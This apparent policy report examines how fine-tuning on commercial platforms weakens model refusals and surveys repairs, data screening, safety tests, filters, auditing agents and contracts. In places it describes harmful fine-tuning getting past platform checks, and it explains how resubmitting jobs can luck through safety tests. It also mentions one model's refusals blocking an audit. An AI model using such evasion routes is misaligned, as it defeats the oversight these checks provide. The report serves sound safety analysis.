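|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

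Task arithmetic was enough when fine-tuning had weakened refusals slightly, but the heavier methods did better when it had weakened them a lot. Many of the repaired models refuse more than the originals did. This may not be an improvement, because the test sets contain only harmful requests and can't show whether the models also refuse harmless ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

The methods differ greatly in how long they take. In a medical case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMerge, which repairs the weights layer by layer, brought the rate back to 72.0% in 4.3 seconds, whereas constrained retraining takes hours. Accuracy on medical exam questions also rose slightly, from 50.6% to 53.1%. But a fast patch can make a model both less safe and worse at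 medicine, and a customer who didn't test it could miss the damage. In a separate run, task arithmetic at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%.

In a second case study, a repair restored general refusals but left most of the fair-lending problem in place. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it stopped refusing requests that would breach fair-lending rules, and 96% of its answers included attributes such as sex or religion in their justifications. Repairing the weights raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original level, but 92% of answers still included such attributes. Adjusting the activations as well lowered this to 83%. The rate was already 67% before fine-tuning, so restoring the original model's refusals could not make it meet fair-lending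 standards.

Access to the weights often determines which methods are possible. The weight repairs in SafeTune require the fine-tuned model and suitable reference models. A customer with an open-weight model can make these repairs before importing the model into Bedrock, but Microsoft would have to make them for a closed GPT model on Azure.

### Anthropic's statement about Claude 3 Haiku

At least one developer has publicly promised that its fine-tuning method protects safety. When Bedrock customers could first fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs."

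The announcement does not describe the technique, which could have been a constraint on the weights, safety examples mixed into the customer's data, or cautious settings. Anthropic gave figures for the benefits of fine-tuning, including a rise in accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6% at moderating online comments, but did not report how often the model complied with harmful requests before or after training. Outsiders can no longer check the claim on Bedrock, since AWS has withdrawn the model from the region where customers could fine-tune it. While the service ran, customers had to test their own fine-tuned models to find out whether the claim held for them.

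## Screening the customer's training data

In data screening, a platform automatically checks the customer's training file before training starts. A classifier scores each example for harmful content, and the platform rejects the job if the classifier finds too much. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists data screening among the checks that providers use, along with tests of the finished model and filters at run time.

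Such a classifier judges the content of each example, so it will usually catch a racist joke or a reply that explains how to hurt someone. Microsoft checks text for four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades the severity as safe, low, medium or high. Most of the insurer's claims letters would presumably be graded safe, though a letter about a stabbing or a suicide might not.

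The classifier scores single examples, but the platform has to accept or reject a whole file. A simple rule would be to reject the file if

(number of examples with severity ≥ τ) > k,

where τ is the severity cut-off and k is the number of bad examples the platform tolerates. The choice of k matters a great deal for large files. When the researchers behind *Safety Offset Learning* ran Llama Guard, Meta's public safety classifier, on a cleaned version of Alpaca, it flagged 0.6% of the examples. If flags fall at random at that rate and k is zero, a file of n examples passes with probability 0.994ⁿ. That is 74% for 50 examples and 0.2% for 1,000, so a platform with no tolerance would turn away nearly every large file of ordinary instructions.

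### Azure's check

Microsoft describes its procedure in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Azure checks the file automatically while importing it. If it finds harmful content above a set severity in any of the four categories, the job fails, and Azure tells the customer which categories were detected and asks them to fix the data. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. Microsoft doesn't give the cut-off τ or the tolerance k.

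Customers can't change the thresholds for the training check. Microsoft lets some customers relax the run-time filters around their models, but those settings don't affect the check. The check runs in a workspace private to the customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure OpenAI account. Microsoft keeps only the final assessment of the model.

The description is undated and mentions only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Azure very likely screens files for GPT-4.1 too. SkillsMP's *azure-ai-fine-tuning*, a guide for coding agents on running Foundry jobs, uses GPT-4.1 mini in its examples and covers what to do when a file fails Azure's data safety check.

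It is unclear whether Azure screens training files for open-weight models. Microsoft's fine-tuning guide covers four such models but mentions no check of their training files for harmful content. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic* places the safety procedure in the documentation for the older version of Foundry, while Microsoft supports open-weight fine-tuning only in the newer interface. A customer training Llama on Azure therefore has no documented assurance that anyone has screened the file.

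Files for reinforcement fine-tuning also have to pass moderation, according to SkillsMP. Azure may reject prompts that ask the model to show its reasoning step by step, because it can take them for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Azure evidently screens for more than the four documented categories of violence, hate, sex and self-harm. But screening the file reveals less about what the model will learn in reinforcement fine-tuning, because the file contains prompts and perhaps reference answers, while the model learns from whatever the grader rewards. A clinic could submit a file with nothing harmful in it and still train the model to give false reassurance by using a grader that rewards it.

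### OpenAI's check

OpenAI has a similar screen but says little about it. Its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes tests of the finished model in 13 categories but doesn't mention a check of the training file. Customers learn of the check when it blocks their file. According to the message a user posted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, on OpenAI's developer forum, the file either has "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The first reason implies that OpenAI tolerates a few such examples. The second concerns the file's purpose, so OpenAI could in principle use it to block a file in which no single example is objectionable. The message doesn't explain how OpenAI would recognise such a file.

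This screen will soon matter much less, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In October 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. Customers who move to Azure to train a closed GPT model will be subject to Microsoft's check instead.

### No documented check at AWS

AWS does not appear to document any screening of training files for harmful content, whether on Bedrock, for its own Nova models or in SageMaker. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers model inputs and outputs. AWS's help pages for failed jobs, *Troubleshooting model customization issues* and *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*, cover issues such as permissions, storage regions and data format. *Preparing data for fine-tuning Understanding models* sets rules for the size and format of Nova training data.

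AWS may still run a check that it hasn't described. It reserves the right to use automated tools to detect activity that breaks its own terms or those of a model's developer, which could include a training job. In *Encryption of custom models*, AWS promises that Bedrock uses fine-tuning data only for fine-tuning. That doesn't necessarily rule out a check, since AWS could treat screening as part of the fine-tuning service, as Microsoft does. But Bedrock customers would be unwise to rely on a check that AWS has never said it runs.

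### False alarms

The evidence on false alarms consists of user reports on public forums. Outsiders can't inspect the files, and customers whose jobs went through had little reason to post, so the complaints show how screening can go wrong but not how often it does.

Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reported that Azure had rejected data for a classifier her organisation was building. The error message read "violence (70)", apparently a count of flagged lines. The lines were in the validation file, which customers use to measure the model's progress, not to train it. Ayala's organisation couldn't remove the lines because the classifier needed them. It already had Microsoft's approval to change its run-time filters, so she asked whether it could adjust the training check too, but Microsoft's published rule doesn't allow this.

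A model can hardly learn to recognise violent text without seeing any, so customers who train moderation models will keep triggering the screen. AWS, by contrast, advertises this use. In *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova*, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, it recommends fine-tuning Nova for content moderation and invites customers to train on their existing datasets.

Customers who try to clean their files first often use OpenAI's public moderation tool, a free classifier built on GPT-4o that scores text for hate, violence, self-harm and other harms. The tool is a poor guide to what the platforms will accept. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) describes training GPT-4o on Azure with conversations that included film and television dialogue. Cohen removed everything the tool flagged, but Azure again rejected the file for violence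 without identifying the lines. Some disagreement is likely because the tool and the Azure screen come from different companies. Azure customers can better predict Azure's decision by running Microsoft's own Content Safety classifier on each line. SkillsMP includes a script that does this, scores each line from 0 to 7 and saves a copy of the file without the lines that fail.

OpenAI's own customers report the same mismatch, which is harder to explain:

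- The user in *Fine-tuning blocked* could not train GPT-4.1 mini on a file in which the public tool had flagged nothing, although OpenAI had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5.
- In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a user first writes that the tool flagged none of the examples and later that it flagged "hardly anything". OpenAI blocked the file.
- An academic who was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse, with some crude language in the examples, started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. Another user in that thread cut a dataset from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.
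- *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* comes from a user whose data had gone through in earlier jobs.

Some of these files may have been less clean than their owners believed. Cohen's script defines a very strict cut-off of 0.001 but never applies it, and uses the tool's ordinary yes-or-no result instead. The user in *Fine-tuning blocked* also mentions a cut-off of 0.001 and may have relied on a similar script. Still, the reports agree that OpenAI's training check is stricter than its public tool, or at least tests for something else.

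A strict screen can also hinder safety work. If it scores requests separately from replies, it could flag every example in which a customer has paired a harmful request with a refusal to preserve the model's safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* counted an example as harmful in its audit if either the request or the reply was harmful, and under that rule a thousand such examples could all be counted as harmful, however well written the refusals. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI explains how its screen treats a harmful request paired with a refusal. OpenAI even suggests that customers whose finished model fails its tests look for areas where they could add training data, which may well mean examples of this sort.

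### Why a clean file can produce an unsafe model

Screening finds harmful examples, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training file contains none. Even a classifier that labeled every example correctly could therefore pass a file that produces an unsafe model.

*Safety Offset Learning* gives the clearest evidence. The researchers built a dataset of harmless content and compared it with four others. They checked each dataset with Llama Guard, trained Llama 3.1 8B on it, and had a judge model score the trained model's answers to three sets of harmful requests, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit harmful help. Before this training, the model scored about 1.0 on AdvBench.

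| Training data | Examples flagged | Harm score, AdvBench | Harm score, HarmBench | Harm score, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful examples | 100% | 4.64 | 3.46 | 3.80 |
| AOA, a comparison set from earlier research | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, cleaned | 0.6% | 1.13 | 1.69 | 1.36 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 0.0% | 1.59 | 2.24 | 1.88 |
| The researchers' own harmless dataset | 0.0% | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.74 |

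Apart from the openly harmful data, the datasets with no flagged examples did more damage than those with some. The researchers had chosen their data to be harmless, so it is unsurprising that none of it was flagged, and few businesses would produce such a file by accident. Ordinary Alpaca examples hardly changed the scores in this test. Still, the table shows that a low share of flagged examples does not mean the resulting model will be safe.

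The effect of a file also depends on the model. In Seth and colleagues' tests, the same programming data ruined one model's refusals and left another's almost intact. A screen that reads only the file cannot distinguish between these cases. *Safety Offset Learning* recommends also judging training data by how it would change the behaviour of the model being trained. Microsoft could attempt this, since it holds both the file and the weights, but it describes no such check.

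Screening categories don't cover some dangerous training data, such as the insecure code and subtly wrong medical advice that made models broadly misaligned in experiments. A content classifier would also detect nothing harmful in the lists of numbers through which a misaligned teacher model passed on its misalignment.

### Raising the cost of deliberate misuse

A defender of screening can reply that it was never meant to guarantee a safe model. Microsoft says one reason for its checks on GPT-4 fine-tuning is to prevent "bad actors" from adapting powerful models. The results in the same table are more encouraging for that purpose. Openly harmful examples did by far the most damage, and Llama Guard flagged all of them. A screen that blocks such files removes the easiest and most effective way to adapt a hosted model for crime. The remaining methods require more skill or are less effective.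 Screening can also help an honest customer whose chat logs contain unnoticed abuse.

The value of screening depends on whether the model's weights are public. Anyone who wants to strip the refusals from Llama can download it and train it where no platform will look at the data. GPT-4.1 can't be downloaded, so a platform's screening is a real obstacle to removing its refusals. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that a closed model that customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open one than policy debates assume. Researchers have got harmful training past such screening on commercial services. Screening will stop careless and unskilled misusers more reliably than determined ones, and it also blocks some honest customers' training jobs.

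## Testing the fine-tuned model and filtering it in use

A clean training file can still produce an unsafe model, so testing the finished model is a more direct check than screening the file. Azure and OpenAI both run such a test and can refuse to release a model that fails. AWS doesn't document one for Bedrock. After release, the main protection outside the model is a run-time filter, which Azure turns on by default and Bedrock customers have to turn on themselves.

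### Azure's pre-deployment test

When training ends, Azure runs a simulated conversation with the new model and scores its answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the same categories it uses to screen training files. If the rate of harmful answers in any category exceeds what Microsoft considers acceptable, the customer can't deploy the model. The customer gets an error message that lists the failed categories, with a request to review the training data and resubmit the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed training run.

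Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* says that the company's evaluations generally use two GPT-4o models. One, fine-tuned for the purpose, sends hostile prompts to the customer's application, and the other labels the answers from very low to high risk. Microsoft says it tests fine-tuned models with its built-in safety metrics, so the pre-deployment test probably works similarly.

Microsoft doesn't publish the acceptable rates, the number of prompts or the share of models that pass. It keeps only the final result, deployable or not deployable. Suppose the limit for violent answers were 5% and fine-tuning raised the rate for the insurer's model from 1% to 4%. The model would still be rated deployable, as it would have been at 1%.

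The number of prompts matters because a model can pass a short test by luck. If Azure's test used 100 prompts per category and allowed five harmful answers, a model that answers harmfully 8% of the time would pass a given category in 18% of tests. Since a blocked job costs nothing, the customer could train the model again and resubmit it. If each version had the same 8% rate, three attempts would give a 45% chance of at least one pass in that category. The real odds depend on figures only Microsoft has and on how much the model's safety varies between identical training runs.

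Azure also runs the test when a customer pauses a job. According to Microsoft, pausing creates a checkpoint that the customer can deploy, but only after the safety evaluations are complete. Customers can pause jobs only for OpenAI models. This requirement suggests that the test covers GPT-4.1 too, although Microsoft doesn't name that model in its description of the test. Microsoft documents no test for Llama and the other open-weight models on Azure. It is also unclear whether Azure tests all three checkpoints that a customer can choose from after a completed job, or only the last.

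Customers can set Azure to deploy a fine-tuned OpenAI model automatically when training succeeds. In that case, no one has to look at the model between the test and the first question from a user.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model if too many of its answers in any category fail. Customers can see the results by category in the job record, which is more detail than Azure's verdict provides. Like Azure, OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, and it advises customers to run their own tests.

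The two tests cover different harms. The table compares them using each company's definitions.

| Kind of output | Azure's four categories | OpenAI's 13 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | yes | yes, divided into eight categories |
| Directions for a violent attack | probably, as violence | yes, as illicit acts |
| Help with malware or fraud | no | yes, as illicit acts |
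| Political or ideological propaganda | only if hateful or violent | if it breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Bad medical, legal or financial advice | only if it falls under self-harm or violence | if it breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Sensitive data | no | if it breaks OpenAI's policies |
| Lying to the user | no | no |

Azure may run a further check that the description of its test leaves out. Microsoft's guide for coding agents lists a "content safety block at deployment" among common errors and gives training data full of personal information as the cause. Personal information isn't one of the four categories in the description.

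Microsoft ranks the ready-made models in its catalogue on WMDP, a set of questions that test knowledge of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that could help someone cause mass harm. But WMDP measures what a model knows, so running it on the insurer's model would reveal little about whether the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. A better addition would be a test that asks the model for malware or pathogens and counts how many requests it fulfils.

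Neither test has a category for emergent misalignment, and both could miss a model that misbehaves mainly when the prompt resembles its training data. Microsoft tells customers to use the same system message in deployment as in training, but doesn't say whether its simulated conversation includes that message.

Whether a model passes also depends on the version of the test. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same seed and settings, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that new jobs should work.

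The reply attributes the failure to a fault on OpenAI's side, and a faulty test is the most likely explanation because the task was so harmless. But the same seed doesn't always reproduce exactly the same model, so the training itself could have changed. Either way, the customer couldn't tell from the result whether the model had become less safe. A faulty test that passes unsafe models would be harder to notice because nobody would complain.

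### What AWS documents for Bedrock

AWS's *Monitor your model customization job* (2026) lists validation, data processing and training as the three stages of a Bedrock job, with no safety test of the finished model. According to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*, the customer gets training metrics and sometimes validation metrics. These measure how well the model fits the examples, but not how it handles a request for a weapon.

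AWS could still run a test without describing it, since its account of the stages leaves out at least one automated check. On its troubleshooting page, AWS warns that a job can fail because "automated tests" have flagged material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. It advises the customer to make sure the training data fits Anthropic's usage policies, so the tests probably examine the training file, although AWS doesn't explain how.

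The message names only Anthropic, whose Claude 3 Haiku is no longer open to new jobs. AWS lists no similar message for Meta, OpenAI or Alibaba, whose models customers have trained on Bedrock more recently. A safety test may exist for those models, but it is undocumented, so customers have no reason to rely on it.

AWS probably runs no safety test on models that customers train elsewhere and import. AWS's *Submit a model import job* describes one check, in which Bedrock confirms that it can run the model's architecture, the general design of its network. AWS also sets conditions on matters such as file format and size, with a 200-gigabyte limit on the weights of a text model. It invites customers to import models they trained from scratch. Such a model may have had no safety training, so a test that required refusals would block one of the uses AWS advertises.

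Amazon's own Nova models have a separate import route. AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* says Bedrock validates the files before importing them, but does not specify what the validation covers.

AWS lets Bedrock customers test a model with their own questions and criteria. Either the customer's employees or people hired by AWS judge the answers. An insurer could use this to compare its fine-tuned model with the base model on harmful requests, but Bedrock does not require it to.

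### Which filters are on

By default, Azure filters traffic to and from all its OpenAI models except Whisper, which transcribes speech. For text models, Microsoft checks prompts and answers in the same four categories and blocks content rated medium severity or higher. It also checks prompts for attempts to get round the model's rules, and answers for protected text and code. If the filter blocks something, the customer's software receives an error or a notice that names the category. Microsoft doesn't mention fine-tuned models separately, but the insurer's model is a deployment of GPT-4.1, so the default filters very likely apply to it.

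The cut-off lets some harmful advice through. Microsoft classifies instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss as low-severity self-harm content, so the default filter would not block them. The filter would not alert a clinic if its fine-tuned model started recommending crash diets.

Microsoft trained and tested these filters in only eight languages, including English, German and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A business that fine-tunes a model for customers who speak Polish or Swahili therefore relies on filters that Microsoft hasn't specifically tested in those languages.

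Bedrock's filter, Guardrails, does nothing until the customer creates a guardrail and chooses what it should block. On its security blog, AWS says that Bedrock's models have built-in safety mechanisms and that customers can add input filters. That division is reasonable for an unmodified model but less so after fine-tuning, because the customer may have weakened the built-in mechanisms.

Since 3 April 2026, a firm's central security team has been able to impose a guardrail on all the firm's AWS accounts (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), Bedrock enforces every guardrail that applies to a request, using the strictest setting where they differ. Staff in the other accounts can't edit the imposed version. Administrators must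 set up the guardrail separately in every region. They must also tell Bedrock to ignore tags that mark only part of a prompt for checking, since an application could otherwise leave the rest unchecked, but the sample policy in AWS's guide follows the tags.

AWS says the imposed guardrail applies to all model calls on Bedrock, which should include calls to fine-tuned models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* lists Guardrails among the tools that customers can use with imported models.

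### Who may weaken the filters

On both platforms, the customer who fine-tunes the model also has considerable control over the filters around it. Microsoft describes all of Azure's default safety policies as configurable, though some changes need its approval, as the case of Ayala's organisation suggests. On Bedrock, the customer's administrators decide whether to use a guardrail. A large firm can have one team train models and another control the filters, but in a small firm the same person may do both.

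AWS is stricter about moderating its own Nova models. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), only organisations with an approved business case can adjust the moderation settings, and only for Nova Lite and Nova Pro. They still can't change certain controls, such as those that protect children and privacy.

Customers who handle disturbing material have the strongest reason to relax a filter. The insurer's claims staff, for example, write letters about assaults and suicides, which a filter may block. These customers' training files also contain such material, so the models with the weakest filters may be among those that most need strong ones. Neither company publishes figures showing how often this happens.

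### What abuse detection sees

Abuse detection looks for signs of misuse in a customer's traffic and can lead the platform to question the customer or suspend the account, whereas a run-time filter stops a single answer. If automated detection on Bedrock finds a possible violation, AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation.

AWS's most specific rules apply to models that Bedrock customers can't fine-tune. When its classifiers flag traffic for OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, except from customers with a temporary exemption, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. The rules expressly exempt gpt-oss-20b, which customers can fine-tune, and don't mention Qwen or Llama. AWS doesn't share the retained traffic with OpenAI or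 Anthropic, so they can't use it to learn how people misuse their models on Bedrock.

AWS is more explicit about customised versions of its own models on SageMaker. Its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that check prompts and answers for harmful content, and statistics that reveal recurring behaviour. No person reads the traffic, and SageMaker doesn't store it. The page covers only Nova Forge models, and AWS has not documented whether it monitors Llama models that customers fine-tune on SageMaker in the same way.

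This kind of detection could reveal a fine-tuned model that produces many flagged answers, even if each answer looks minor. Like data screening, it would probably miss subtly wrong medical advice.

### Whether a filter can make up for lost refusals

If a filter stops most of what the model lets through, a customer might reasonably accept weaker refusals. Let h₀ be the harmful compliance rate before fine-tuning, h₁ the rate afterwards, and m the share of harmful answers that the filter misses. The share of harmful requests that succeed against the fine-tuned model with the filter on is h₁ · m. This is lower than for the original model without a filter if

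m < h₀ / h₁.

In Asif and Amiri's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 7% to about 35%. To bring the rate below 7% again, a filter would have to miss fewer than 20% of the harmful answers. AWS says its Guardrails filter can block up to 88% of harmful content. If it misses only 12%, 4.2% of harmful requests would succeed. A Bedrock customer who first switches on a guardrail when deploying a fine-tuned model could therefore end up safer than with the original model and no guardrail.

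This argument is weaker for Azure customers because their filter was already on. With the same numbers, the share of harmful requests that succeed would rise from 0.84% to 4.2%.

The argument also assumes that the filter looks for the kind of harm the model produces. If a share q of the harmful answers falls outside the filter's categories, the overall miss rate becomes

m′ = (1 − q) · m + q.

With q at 25% and m at 12%, the filter misses 34% of harmful answers, and 11.9% of harmful requests succeed. That is a higher share than for the original model without a filter. Customers can reduce q on Bedrock by adding their own forbidden topics, but only the topics they anticipate.

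AWS's 88% is a best case for text and images together, and AWS doesn't say how the figure changes for fine-tuned models. It could rise or fall. Fraser and colleagues found that some of GPT-4o mini's hate speech became more abusive after training, which should make it easier to catch, but subtly wrong advice would be harder to catch. Neither Microsoft nor AWS gives results for fine-tuned models with the filter on and off. Most of the research on the erosion of safeguards tested open-weight models without a platform's filter.

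A customer can fill part of this gap by sending the same harmful requests to the base model and the fine-tuned model, both with the filter on. The customer then counts how many harmful answers get through from each. On Azure, the filter may block a prompt before the model sees it, so a low count doesn't show that the model would have refused. If someone later relaxes the filter, the customer has to test again.

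### Auditing agents

A fixed set of questions can also miss harmful training that a customer wants to hide, because some models answer a standard test safely and misbehave only on certain kinds of prompt. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI investigator could find such models before a platform releases them.

Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, with tools to read the training file, query the original and fine-tuned models, run the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, and adapt those requests to patterns it found in the file. It then gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight deliberately harmful fine-tuned models and five trained on harmless data, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. All were GPT models the team had fine-tuned through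 OpenAI's service, and the harmful ones had passed OpenAI's existing checks.

The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that raised an alarm. The cut-off score determines how many audits of harmless models also raise one.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
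| File, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| File and both models, with ten audits reviewed by an eleventh | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard requests, the study's closest match to Azure's and OpenAI's tests, detected fewer than one in five of the unsafe models at a 1% false-alarm rate. The detection rate should be higher for ordinary unsafe models, because the researchers chose models that evade such tests. The auditor did much better when it read the training file and adapted its questions to it. Microsoft could do the same, since it already holds the file and both models. A customer can do something similar by wording some harmful requests in the style of its own training examples.

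Even the best result would be hard to use on a busy platform. Let p be the share of jobs that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that point to a malicious job is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p)).

If one job in a thousand is malicious, a detection rate of 56.2% with 1% false alarms means that about 19 of every 20 alarms would concern an honest customer. The 1% is also uncertain, since it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Egler and colleagues say the method needs more work before platforms can rely on it. A newer model might be a better auditor, but a stronger one isn't always usable. The team chose Sonnet over the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to deal with some of the dangerous material.

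Some of the false alarms reflected real weaknesses in the models' safeguards. One harmless model, trained on text in Kashmiri, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. The auditor also found slight damage to safeguards in other models trained on harmless data. The study counts these alarms as errors because nobody meant any harm, but an honest customer would want to know about the damage. A platform could report such findings as a warning without blocking the model. Azure's check doesn't allow this because its only verdicts are deployable and not deployable.

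## What contracts, licences and company safety frameworks say about responsibility

A business that fine-tunes a partner model takes on most of the responsibility for the result. Microsoft and AWS leave customers to test the fine-tuned model, and developers withdraw much of the legal protection they offer once someone modifies their model. None of them promises to pay if the fine-tuned model fulfils a harmful request that the base model would have refused. Their published terms don't require anyone to compare the two models' refusals.

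### Whose terms apply

A Bedrock customer agrees to both AWS's terms and the model developer's. AWS classes partner models as third-party content, for which it gives no warranty. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, some developers, such as Anthropic and Cohere, sell their models to the customer directly. AWS sells others, including Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen, and passes on the licence the developer published with the weights.

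A customer can accept a developer's terms without anyone at the firm having read them, because AWS has simplified access to models on Bedrock so that acceptance is automatic. Administrators can still limit staff to models whose licences the firm's lawyers have reviewed.

On Azure, Microsoft's contract with the customer includes extra terms for some partner models. Meta isn't a party to that contract, but it can enforce the Llama terms against the customer.

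AWS updated its Service Terms on 11 May 2026 and several times afterwards, most recently on 13 October. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks contract changes, mentions no change to the fine-tuning rules in its summaries of the later versions.

### Who owns the derivative

AWS promises the customer exclusive use of a fine-tuned model, but not ownership. Under the AWS Service Terms, the model's original developer can't access the fine-tuned version, and AWS will access it only to run the service or obey the law. This protects the customer's trade secrets. It also means that Meta, which knows how it trained Llama to refuse harmful requests, can't check whether a Bedrock customer's fine-tuned version still refuses them.

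Stability AI, which makes image models, divides ownership most clearly in its Bedrock terms. The customer owns the improvements from its fine-tuning, as far as the law recognises rights in them, and Stability keeps the base model. If the customer used LoRA, it would own the small trained matrices B and A, and Stability would own the base model's weights W. The customer can use its improvements only through Bedrock, and B and A are useless without W.

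Cohere likewise makes no claim to changes that result solely from fine-tuning on the customer's data, and neither does Mistral on Azure under Microsoft's extra terms. Anthropic's main terms for Bedrock give the customer ownership of the model's outputs but don't mention ownership of a fine-tuned model.

For its own service, Microsoft (2024) promises that models fine-tuned on a customer's data will be available only to that customer. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* adds that customers can't download fine-tuned versions of the catalogue models that Microsoft hosts, but can delete them at any time. A customer who finds that its fine-tuned model is unsafe can therefore delete it, but may be unable to give the weights to an outside expert to examine.

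### Who must test it

Both platforms leave testing mainly to the customer. When a business builds its own application on Azure, Microsoft considers the customer responsible for the fine-tuning and the application's safety systems. In the April 2025 version of its code of conduct, Microsoft requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and continuously, control inputs and outputs, and give users a way to report abuse. Customers who build agents must also monitor what the agents do and be able to intervene.

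These duties are broad but vague. They apply to the whole application, so the insurer could argue that it had met them by checking its claims letters for accuracy and tone, without ever sending the model a harmful request. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* gives more specific advice, though it isn't contractually binding. It advises customers to list the likely harms, write prompts that might provoke them, repeat the tests regularly and prepare to roll the system back. Microsoft also suggests reading the developer's safety report on the model, but that report can only describe the model before the customer changed it.

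AWS requires less. Its responsible AI policy requires customers to assess risks, test and arrange human oversight if they use AI for "consequential decisions", which include medical diagnosis, hiring, lending and legal or financial advice. This rule clearly covers a clinic's chatbot, but it may not cover a model that only improves the wording of claims letters, even though fine-tuning could weaken that model's refusals just as much. For other uses, AWS says customers should evaluate outputs for accuracy and appropriateness.

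In their Bedrock terms, the developers Anthropic and Cohere also make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its purpose. Anthropic requires the customer to warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, so some of the checking falls to end users.

Black Forest Labs, another developer of image models, is unusual in explicitly naming fine-tuned versions. Under Microsoft's extra terms, customers must either filter out unlawful content or review images before distributing them, and must monitor their users for abuse. These duties apply equally to the original model and anything the customer makes from it, but they don't include testing whether fine-tuning has made the model less safe.

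Microsoft asks customers for written proof of testing in one area, copyright. Under its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a customer who wants to keep Microsoft's legal protection must test whether its application reproduces other people's work, keep a report of the results and produce it if someone makes a claim. Microsoft could ask for a similar report on harmful requests, and could base it on its own pre-deployment test.

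### Which uses are banned

AWS bans deliberate disinformation, harassment, abuse of minors, unlawful surveillance and weapons that kill without human authorisation, among other uses. It also forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality". A customer who trained away a model's refusals on purpose would probably break this rule, but an insurer that removed them unintentionally by fine-tuning the model on harmless claims letters would not.

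Microsoft's general rule has no such limit. It bans any use of the company's services that can inflict harm on people, organisations or society. Read literally, this would cover accidental harm from a derivative, but the rule is so broad that a customer can't predict from the wording when Microsoft will enforce it.

Microsoft lets customers use otherwise prohibited content to train safety systems, and to fine-tune models so that people can't generate such content with them. For example, a company may train a classifier to recognise violence, or fine-tune a model on refusals to harmful requests. Customers may use any harmful output only for internal evaluation and reporting. Even when the contract permits the work, Azure's automatic screen may reject the training file, as happened to Ayala's organisation.

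AWS forbids customers to generate content with its AI services for the express purpose of training a model, unless the service permits it. A Bedrock customer who wants to protect a model's refusals by training it on its own answers, as in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, should first check that the rules for that model allow it.

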